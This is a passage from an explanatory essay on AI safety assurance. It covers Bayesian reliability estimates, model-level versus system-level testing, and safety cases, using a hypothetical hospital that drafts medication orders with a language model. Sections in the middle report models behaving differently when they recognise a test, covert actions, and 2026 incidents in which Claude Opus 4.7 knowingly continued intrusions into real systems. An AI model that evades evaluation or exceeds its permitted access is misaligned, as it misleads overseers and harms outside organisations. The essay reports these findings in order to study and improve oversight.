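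Structured procedures for questioning experts, such as the one Murray and colleagues used, can reveal mistakes and disagreements. They cannot replace the missing outcome data, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from.

Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless defend probabilities. Engineers who reject probabilities still claim that their preferred methods produce safer systems, which is a claim about how often accidents will happen. Littlewood and Strigini see it as a benefit when a calculation reveals that the grounds for confidence in a system are weak. They also want assessors to state how sure they are of each claim and of the assumptions behind it.

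The hospital can see why this matters. Suppose it completes its three-year trial, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the trial was unrepresentative and that the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Even if the rate is otherwise 5 in a million, the expected rate is

$$0.95 \times \frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx \frac{55}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

More than 90% of that figure comes from the doubt about the trial. The hospital would therefore gain more from checking whether the trial was representative than from extending it for another year. The 5% is a judgement and could be wrong, but leaving it out would mean assuming it is zero.

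### Starting from a limited belief

An assessor can use prior knowledge without claiming to know the probability of every possible failure rate. In a conservative Bayesian calculation, the assessor states only a limited belief, then works out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that belief and the evidence.

Suppose the hospital is 90% sure, from the drills and from experience elsewhere, that the rate of harmful orders is at most 1 in a million. It wants to be confident that the rate is at most 5 in a million. In the worst case, the 90% belongs entirely to a rate of exactly 1 in a million, and the other 10% to a rate just above 5 in a million, which would be the hardest dangerous rate to detect. If $\theta$ is the initial belief, $a$ the lower rate and $b$ the higher one, then after $n$ harmless orders the hospital's confidence that the rate is at most $b$ is at least

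$$\frac{\theta e^{-na}}{\theta e^{-na} + (1-\theta)e^{-nb}}$$

After 200,000 harmless orders this comes to 95%, so the hospital needs one year instead of three. How much time it saves depends on its initial belief. If the hospital were only 50% sure at the start, its guaranteed confidence after the same year would be 69%. The hospital has to defend the 90% with evidence, since the method does not supply it, but critics then have one stated belief to challenge.

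An engineer can start from the belief that a simple piece of software never fails. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development and proofs are better evidence for that belief than for any particular failure rate. A few lines of code that block every dose above a maximum might well be perfect. If an engineer is 90% sure that they are, about 150,000 successful tests would give 95% confidence that the code lets through at most 5 in a million of the doses it should block. A computer could run these tests quickly, because the right response to any order above the maximum is to block it. The engineer couldn't start from the same belief about the language model, because it already drafts dangerous doses.

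This suggests how the hospital could avoid relying on a tiny failure rate it cannot demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so designers had to add separate safeguards. The hospital could assume that the model exceeds the maximum dose in 1 of 100 drafts, which is far worse than it measured, and that the blocking code misses 1 in 10,000 of those. This gives an overdose rate of 1 in a million even if the pharmacist and the nurse catch nothing. Testing the code to a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 takes only about 30,000 orders. However, the calculation covers only doses above the maximum in the table.

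## What tests of a model show about the system around it

The hospital would need years to show that its whole system rarely harms patients, but its supplier can test the model in an afternoon. In this component-level evaluation, the supplier collects old notes from doctors for which pharmacists have already agreed on the right dose, has the model draft an order for each, and counts the dangerous orders. The hospital needs to know how much it can learn from the result about what will happen once pharmacists, nurses and ordering software are involved.

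### The case for testing the model

Testing a model alone is cheap. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) put the same exam questions to language models and to people who could chat with those models. Automated runs produced about 119,000 answers from the models, compared with about 14,500 from people. Each participant in the main study earned $5 plus ten cents for every correct answer.

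Automated tests are also easy to repeat and compare. The supplier can run the same notes through next year's model, or a rival's, and any difference in the scores comes from the models. If two hospitals compared their rates of harmful orders, a difference could also come from their staff, patients or software.

The supplier can also act on the result, because it controls the model's training, though not how each hospital uses it. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) note that developers use these tests to guide their work on a model, and that the results can give early warning of harm. They call testing a model's capabilities "critical, but insufficient".

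Finally, the capabilities a model lacks limit what anyone can build with it. If a model cannot provide information about making viruses, a product that relies on it for that information will not help anyone make one. Developers' capability thresholds depend on this reasoning. But a test shows only what the model did with the testers' prompts. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% of the time on its own, but that a person chatting with it got right. In nearly half of those conversations, the model itself had supplied the right answer. A low score therefore shows a limit only if the testers have tried hard to get the best out of the model, with the tools and help that real users will have.

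### The case for testing the system

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email can look like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful content is in the linked page or attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

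Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they say that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people will rely on flawed medical advice. The hospital's supplier could therefore accept their argument and still test its model for wrong doses. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and objected to blanket statements that exclude either. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that testing and training models for safety is not useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

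The phishing argument is strongest for a model that only writes text for someone else to use. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the linked page and collects the stolen passwords has much more evidence of phishing, so testing whether it refuses makes more sense. A criminal could still divide the work so that no single model has all of that evidence.

Weidinger and colleagues turn the case for wider testing into three layers of evaluation, drawing on Leveson's work on system safety.

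| Layer | What evaluators study | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model's outputs, training data and filters | The share of drafts with a dangerous dose |
| Human interaction | What happens when people use the system | The share of dangerous drafts that pharmacists approve |
| Systemic impact | Effects on institutions, the economy or the environment | Whether new pharmacists still learn to work out doses themselves |

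They use misinformation as an example. A capability test counts a model's false statements, a study of users shows whether people believe them, and a study of society might show whether trust in the news is falling. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. The team collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that it knew of in October 2023, and few went beyond the capability layer. About three quarters of all the evaluations tested text, and none tested video. Researchers have since done more studies with users, including Chang and colleagues' experiment.

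### How users change the outcome

Chang and colleagues tested two models, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. They asked each model every question 50 times. They also recruited 650 people online for the main study. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with the help of one of the models, which they could prompt however they liked. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to try each of the nine questions themselves before they could chat with the model.

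Benchmarks often require a model to answer with a single letter. Scores from such tests differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. The difference fell to 10 points when the model could answer in its own words, as it would in a chat. The supplier could cheaply make a similar improvement by testing its model on notes as untidy as the ones doctors write.

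In mathematics, people did better with GPT-4o than alone, but worse than GPT-4o on its own. The model's score on each question was also a poor guide to which questions people would get right with its help. The correlation between the two was about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match. It would have been about 0.9 if working with a person had made no difference.

Most of the errors seem to have come from how people asked their questions. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the person gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. People often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the model needed. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations, so the 36% figure is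 less certain than the accuracy scores. A doctor who leaves a patient's kidney disease out of a note would cause the same problem, and a test that uses only complete notes would not reveal it.

The effect of users can also change which model is worth buying. GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama when each worked alone. With users, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if people had to try the question themselves first. The gap narrowed partly because people sometimes noticed Llama's mistakes.

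A better model might bring no benefit. Suppose the hospital replaces its model with one that drafts 100 dangerous doses a year instead of 200. If pharmacists come to trust the new model and miss 10% of its dangerous drafts instead of 5%, ten will get past them each year, as before.

### When people and models do better together

Users can also do better than the model alone. People using Llama were more accurate than the model on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a task much closer to the invented hospital's. Six pharmacists in Singapore looked for 91 prescribing errors in 40 realistic patient cases, with and without help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model. The model alone had found 51% when the team selected it.

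With so few pharmacists, these differences were not statistically significant. The result was more encouraging for errors that could cause serious harm, of which the model caught 52% alone and 66% with a pharmacist. But with the model's help, pharmacists' accuracy on wrong dosing fell from 52% to 43%. The average improvement would therefore mislead the hospital, whose main worry is wrong doses. Ong and colleagues note that the model's training data was broad, not limited to carefully selected medication content or the latest dosing guidelines. They also cite an earlier finding that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse.

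The software around a model can help as well. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. Some prepared for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot that had minimal instructions, and others with an agent designed to guide them through set steps. Clinicians rated the agent's conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient, while safety was similarly high in both groups. Participants answered a survey right after the conversation, so these results do not show whether their appointments went better.

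### Tools, permissions and combined parts

A model's test score stays the same when someone gives the model more power to act. In the hospital's original event tree, the model drafts 200 dangerous doses a year and one reaches a patient. If the hospital let the model set infusion pumps directly, all 200 could reach patients. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue that most risk models should assess the whole AI system, including its tools, interfaces and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out a task in several steps).

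Parts that pass their own tests can also cause harm when combined, as in accidents where no component fails. Suppose the model writes the total daily dose, and the ordering software treats that number as the amount to give each time. The model's doses are correct and the software works as its designers intended, but a patient who takes the drug three times a day gets three times the right amount. The supplier and the software company would find this only by testing their products together.

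Weidinger and colleagues give an example from systems that produce both text and images. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless next to a picture of a skunk but may be harassment next to a picture of a group of people. A filter that checked captions and pictures separately would pass both pairings. Rismani and colleagues point out that commercial products often combine several models, data sets and interfaces, so they have many places where parts can interact like this.

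### Models that recognise a test

The surroundings also affect a model's behaviour directly if it acts differently when it recognises a test. This doesn't require the model to be conscious, only that its behaviour depends on cues that distinguish tests from ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of ordinary tasks and a share $q$ of the tests it recognises. If it recognises a share $r$ of all tests, and behaves normally in the others, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

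$$m = (1-r)\,p + r\,q$$

If a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 91% of the true rate when it recognises 9% of the tests, but only 10% of the true rate when it recognises 90% of them. Tests can also overstate the rate. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave worse in a test because it detects that the test is a simulation and its actions will have no consequences.

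Nobody knows $r$ precisely. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one behavioural evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that developers usually get such figures by having another model read the tested model's written reasoning. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, so the true share could be higher.

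The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In experiments by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues made similar changes to the reasoning of models with publicly available weights, and found that their answers changed little or not at all. The two studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so both findings could be right. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Assessors therefore have reason to doubt a result when a model often recognises the test, but they cannot conclude from this that the result is wrong. In one case, an outside evaluator had enough doubt that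 it declined to issue an assessment of a model's behaviour.

Models' ability to recognise tests also makes it harder to tell whether safety training has worked. After OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, the models acted covertly less often in tests, but they had also become better at recognising their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests.

The hospital can largely avoid the problem by having the model draft orders for real notes as they arrive, while doctors still write the orders that staff carry out. The model then receives the same input as in normal use. Developers can't do this when the behaviour they want to study would be dangerous outside a simulation.

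### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

Some Claude models made the opposite mistake and treated real computer systems as part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which the models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment, the machines were connected to the internet. In six runs, models gained access to real systems at three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

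The models could not have reached those organisations if the machines had been sealed off, as Anthropic and Irregular both believed they were. The models also ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds before public release, to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how likely the public versions are to do the same.

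The system around the models made the harm possible, but the models' behaviour also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out four of the six runs. It recognised each time that the target was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That description fits the open connection but is less convincing for Opus 4.7's four runs, and Anthropic was judging its own products. Anthropic also warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they do not establish that newer models behave better.

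An STPA analyst would notice that the staff had a wrong process model too, and that no feedback corrected it. The first incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, when a similar case at OpenAI led it to review 141,006 runs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Someone who read the transcripts of 500 randomly chosen runs would have had only about a 2% chance of finding any of the six. Checking the internet connections before the tests began would have been much easier, and Anthropic lists this among the precautions that could have prevented the incidents.

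### Why system tests are hard

System tests cost more because they need people, so many developers use a second language model to play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop and ask an AI agent for help with 165 tasks. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. Simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at once and complained less when something went wrong.

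The study also raises doubts about how such tests measure success. The benchmark automatically scores an attempt by checking whether the final state of a database matches the expected one. People judged about 71% of the attempts that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. An attempt can fail the check because the agent solved the problem in another valid way.

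Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The hospital could not correct for such errors by subtracting a fixed amount from a simulated score.

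Training a simulator on real conversations somewhat improves its predictions. Chang and colleagues trained one on part of their data and used it to predict how people would do on new questions. For GPT-4o, the correlation with people's real results rose from 0.41 to 0.63. For Llama it reached 0.65, but testing Llama alone and letting it answer in its own words had already given 0.61. Training the simulator also required thousands of real conversations, so researchers still had to recruit people.

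Access is another obstacle. The supplier cannot see the hospital's records, and the hospital cannot see how the supplier trained the model. Outsiders usually depend on a developer's cooperation, and Rismani and colleagues chose their three cases partly because they could work closely with the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers have little reason to look hard for misuse they cannot prevent, because finding it would force them to admit that they were knowingly releasing a model people could use for harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead tests for misuse.

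A system may change before a test of it is finished. Newer models have since replaced the one that Ong and colleagues' pharmacists used. A supplier can also change a model without changing its name, so *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of how models answer medical questions, advises researchers to record the exact version they test. *MIRA* also reports results for an instruction meant to stop models from omitting useful information. The instruction helped some models but made another worse on one measure, so a fix that works for one version needs testing again on the next. Users change too, and some effects, such as growing trust in the model, may appear only after months of use.

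As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compare agents widely in simulation, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. After every update, the hospital could similarly run the new model on all its old notes, then use a training copy of the software to give its pharmacists 60 drafts with known dangerous doses, mixed in with ordinary drafts. The pharmacists would approve about three of the 60 if they still missed 5%, and about twelve if they had come to trust the model too much and missed 20%. A test this small would detect a rise from 5% to 20% but could easily miss a rise to 8%.

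## Assurance cases for whole systems

The hospital now has a test score for its model, an event tree that predicts one harmful order a year, and a set of requirements from STPA. Its managers still have to decide whether this evidence justifies using the system. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about the system, and a safety case is an assurance case whose claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare organisations and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

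### From a claim to its evidence

An assurance case starts with a top claim, usually that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The claim needs a context that specifies the system, its surroundings and what "acceptably" means. The case then divides the claim into sub-claims, and divides those again until each is narrow enough for a test result or an inspection record to support it.

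Wherever a claim is divided into lower claims, the author has to explain why the lower claims are enough to establish the one above. Without this reasoning, even good evidence can fail to support a claim. Feakins and colleagues found a published template for AI developers in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. A model's failure on a set of hacking tests supports that claim only if someone can explain why the tests cover the attacks that matter.

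Many authors draw the case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common format, rectangles contain claims, parallelograms contain reasoning and circles contain evidence. A reader can quickly spot a claim with nothing beneath it, but still has to judge whether the reasoning is sound.

A defeater is a doubt that would undo part of the case if it were justified. Suppose the hospital claims that its two checks together stop 99.5% of dangerous drafts, because pharmacists caught 95% in drills and nurses caught 90%. A month in which ten dangerous doses reached patients would count directly against the claim. If the drills had used only typed notes, the evidence would be weaker. Even if both drill results were right, the calculation would fail if nurses checked less carefully after seeing a pharmacist's approval. Whoever writes the case has to answer each doubt or record it as a risk the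 managers have accepted.

### A case for the hospital

Suppose doctors' own orders would harm one patient a year on the same wards, and the managers adopt that as their limit.

| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | On the listed wards, wrong doses harm no more than one patient a year, and patients get urgent drugs on time | Sub-claims A, B and D |
| A | The system enforces every safety constraint from the STPA | Tests with dummy records, such as changing a weight after approval to see whether the software blocks the order |
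| B | At most one dangerous draft a year gets past both checks | The event tree, with miss rates from drills |
| C, which supports B | The model drafts a dangerous dose in at most 1 of 1,000 orders | The model's results on notes from these wards |
| D | Staff would notice if A, B or C stopped being true | Monitoring records, and the name of the person who can suspend the model |

The STPA constraints are used as sub-claims because each is already a statement of something the system must do. The probability estimate supports B. The model's test result enters one level lower, as an input to the event tree, so a better score would improve only that input.

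A and B also cover different accidents. The event tree would not include the child who received 150 mg, because the model's draft was correct for the recorded weight and nobody would have counted it as dangerous. The test with the changed weight under A covers that case.

The most serious doubts concern B. If both checks relied on the same faulty database, or if nurses trusted the approvals, the estimate would rise above one harmful order a year and defeat the top claim. The hospital could give the nurses a separately compiled table of maximum doses and hide the approvals from them, but it would then need evidence that these changes work.

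Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases cannot replace risk modelling, because safety cases are not meant to list every scenario or estimate how likely and severe each one is. They want risk models to feed into safety cases, as the event tree does here.

### Operational design domains

Much of a case's context is the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from driverless cars. As Khlaaf points out, a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in a storm. The hospital's domain might include a list of wards, legible notes, a particular version of the model and at least two pharmacists on duty. A faint photocopy falls outside that domain, so the software should return it to the doctor. The clinic with the old copier could join only after someone extended the domain and collected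 new evidence.

Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that assessors define such a domain for AI systems in general, including models that handle both text and images. Her scheme has five categories.

| Category | What it covers | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Drafting medication orders |
| Users and agents | People who use, build or oversee the system, and people it affects | Doctors, pharmacists, nurses and patients |
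| Vector | The data, software or interface through which harm could arise | The doctor's note, the pharmacist's screen |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, language and similar traits | Children, or patients who speak another language |
| Assets | Data, money, equipment and staff | Patients' records |

An assessor goes through combinations of these categories and asks what hazards each could produce. In one of Khlaaf's examples, software for detecting skin cancer may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. She rates this hazard "critical" and "probable". The assessor then proposes fixes and rates each hazard again, until no unacceptable risk remains. Khlaaf's method does not show how to arrive at a likelihood rating such as "probable", which she leaves to later research.

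The second category also includes nine roles for a "human in the loop", which Khlaaf takes from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price. The person's role may be to correct errors, slow a process down or be accountable when it goes wrong. The hospital's case needs pharmacists who correct errors. If managers allow them one minute per draft, they may mostly be accountable for errors instead of correcting them.

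The categories are more useful for finding hazards than for setting boundaries. "Human health" doesn't specify which orders the software should refuse, so the hospital would still have to write measurable limits.

### Models sold for any purpose

Khlaaf thinks general-purpose models have been intractable to assess because they have no defined domain and too many uses. She compares them with aircraft. Aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. By analogy, assessors should do a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model, rather than first trying to evaluate it for every conceivable task.

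This suits the hospital, which knows its wards and can reject orders from outside them. The comparison with aviation also allows for component tests. Regulators certify aircraft engines separately, with stated operating limits, and the aircraft's maker must then show that the engine is suitable for that aircraft. A model's supplier could likewise publish test results and limits for customers to use in their own assurance cases.

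The proposal is less suited to a general-purpose chatbot sold to the public. A parent might ask it how much medicine to give a child, with no pharmacist to check the answer. The company could declare medical doses outside the domain, but a line in the terms of use would not stop the parent from asking. The model would have to recognise and refuse such questions, and criminals would disguise theirs. Some dangers also arise before anyone has chosen a use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. For that stage, a developer could define the domain as the training and testing environment, which it controls.

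### Assuring a component and assuring a system

Researchers at the University of York have published separate methods for components and whole systems. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from 2021, covers a component such as the software that detects pedestrians for a driverless car. Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), from 2022, covers the whole car in its surroundings. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers driverless vehicles and other autonomous products throughout their life cycles.

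| | AMLAS | SACE | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | Safety requirements that the system's engineers have given to the component | What the system will do, and where | A product that will operate without human supervision |
| **Required work** | Turn these into requirements for the model, justify the data and the training, test the model on data its developers have not used, and check how it fits into the system | Find hazardous scenarios, define safe operation, derive requirements, justify the design, and plan for failures and for leaving the operating domain | Write a safety case that covers a long list of topics, get an independent assessment, and monitor the product in use |
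| **Result** | An argument that the component meets its requirements | An argument that the system is safe in its surroundings | A safety case that an assessor can check for gaps |

Requirements pass from SACE to AMLAS, and arguments, evidence and assumptions pass back. In the hospital, the system team would start from the constraint that no patient may receive an overdose, and might then require that at most 1 in 1,000 drafts exceed the safe maximum dose for the patient's recorded weight. The model team would test this and report the result and any limits of the test, such as having included no notes from the maternity ward. The system team would then have to keep the model off that ward or ask for more tests.

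Even if the model met this requirement perfectly, the child would still receive an overdose because the recorded weight was out of date. Only the system team could find that hazard. If the team missed it, a flawless AMLAS case would not reveal the omission, because AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given.

AMLAS also assumes that a team can justify the model's data and training. A hospital that buys a general-purpose model cannot see either, and the supplier finished training before the hospital had written its requirements. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, also at York, extend their methods to such models. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument combines SACE and AMLAS with an ethical argument about how a system distributes benefits and risks. They pay particular attention to dangerous behaviour that emerges from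 the abilities of advanced models. In the ethical argument, the hospital might examine whether the model makes more mistakes for patients whose notes a translator has written. The BIG argument gives the hospital's safety case a place for evidence about the model's training, but the supplier still has to provide it.

UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a number of test miles. The manufacturer chooses its claims and defends them, and can argue that a listed topic does not apply to its product. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the case. As one such indicator, the hospital could count approvals that went through after a patient's weight had changed. A single such approval would disprove sub-claim A, so the hospital could learn that its case was wrong without waiting for a patient to be harmed.

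### Safety cases for frontier AI

Safety cases for the most advanced AI models became an active research topic in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) listed sixteen arguments that a case could include and rated each on how soon a developer could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument got the top rating on all three. Anthropic published sketches of safety cases the same year and said a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

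The UK's AI Security Institute has since written safety case templates, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims and arguments in such cases. Some are claims that a system is safe, while others hold only under stated constraints or rest on the system's capabilities. The hospital's top claim is constrained because it applies only to the listed wards.

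Feakins and colleagues, who work at York, argue that this research uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the method. Most of the published cases argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. An AI developer could similarly train a model in a way that limits its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but a case written after training comes too late to influence that decision. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that several of the papers they criticise mention earlier stages of development, but find the discussion thin.

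In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents at an earlier stage, before developers continue any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

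Under the proposal, developers would check training data for tasks that reward cheating, track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026). Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

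These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's release or its use inside the company. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, a model that learns to cheat during training may also cheat when customers use it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), called the guidelines a good list of aspirations and far better than current practice. But he doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also wanted developers to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

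In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. During training it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, but once people use the model it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on product controls, so an argument that works for training can't be reused unchanged for release. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants its proposed limits to apply industry-wide partly because its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

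### Putting a number on confidence

Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Readers also need to know how much to trust that claim. In the hospital example, the claim is "at most one patient a year", and an assessor might be 90% confident that it is true.

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a top claim from confidence in the claims below it. The simplest is to multiply the confidence levels. If the hospital's assessor is 95% confident in each of A, B and D, and treats them as independent, the result is 86%. If the author then divides A into ten constraints, and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the result falls to 54%, although the author has only described the same system in more detail. Averaging can hide a false claim. If eleven of the twelve claims are certainly true and the other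 is certainly false, the average is 92%, even though a patient may die because that one claim is false.

Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*, examined twelve more sophisticated methods. They altered the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. The inventors had mostly supported their methods with a worked example that gave a sensible answer, rather than with experiments or historical studies. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

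Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby take a different approach in Assurance 2.0, which they have developed since 2020. They first ask whether the top claim would have to be true if all the sub-claims were true. A false sub-claim then breaks the argument instead of slightly lowering an average. Only when the logic holds do they consider probabilities, and one of their methods adds up the doubts:

$$P(\text{top claim false}) \le \sum_i P(\text{sub-claim } i \text{ false})$$

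If an assessor has 5% doubt about each of three sub-claims, the doubt about the top claim is at most 15%, even if the sub-claims depend on each other. Any doubt about the reasoning that connects the claims adds to that limit.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask how well each piece of evidence $E$ distinguishes a claim $C$ from its opposite. One measure they use is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

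Suppose the hospital hides approvals and claims that nurses therefore miss only 10% of dangerous doses, while a critic thinks they still miss 50%. In a test with 20 dangerous orders, the nurses miss two. That result is about 1,600 times as probable if the hospital is right as it is if the critic is right. A survey in which nurses say they check every order carefully would provide almost no evidence, because they would probably say so either way.

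This avoids the worst results of multiplying and averaging. But the assessor still has to supply the 5% doubts, and dividing a claim into ten parts can still inflate their sum. Graydon and Holloway's demand for validation also applies, since a valid formula doesn't show that assessors who report a 5% doubt are wrong only one time in twenty.

### Confirmation bias

Leveson has argued that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire. The people preparing the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave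 suggested calling such documents "risk cases" to change how people approached them. According to Feakins and colleagues, Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

Feakins and colleagues report a similar worry about AI developers from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that a document written to confirm a decision is only "paper safety". This is a fair defence of the method, but the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience of safety engineering, so knowing the proper method is evidently not enough to prevent paper safety.

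Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter the bias by requiring authors to record defeaters and explain how they answered each one. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which staff imagine that a training run has gone wrong and explain why. Both make it easier to raise doubts, but neither ensures that anyone thinks of the right ones. OpenAI's managers would also be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and any incidents. That gives them a reason to make training safer, but it could also make them reluctant to record a doubt that would delay their own project. A reviewer from outside the company would not have that conflict, provided the company could not choose a more agreeable reviewer next time.

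## Which method finds more hazards and which supports decisions

An assurance case can address only the hazards that somebody has found. Supporters of STPA say it finds more hazards than older methods, and a few researchers have tested this by having people apply different methods to the same system.

### An experiment with students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) gave 21 students at the University of Stuttgart three systems to analyse: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and TCAS, the collision warning system for aircraft. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used fault trees on one system, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on another and STPA on the third. The pairings differed between groups, so each system was analysed once with each method.

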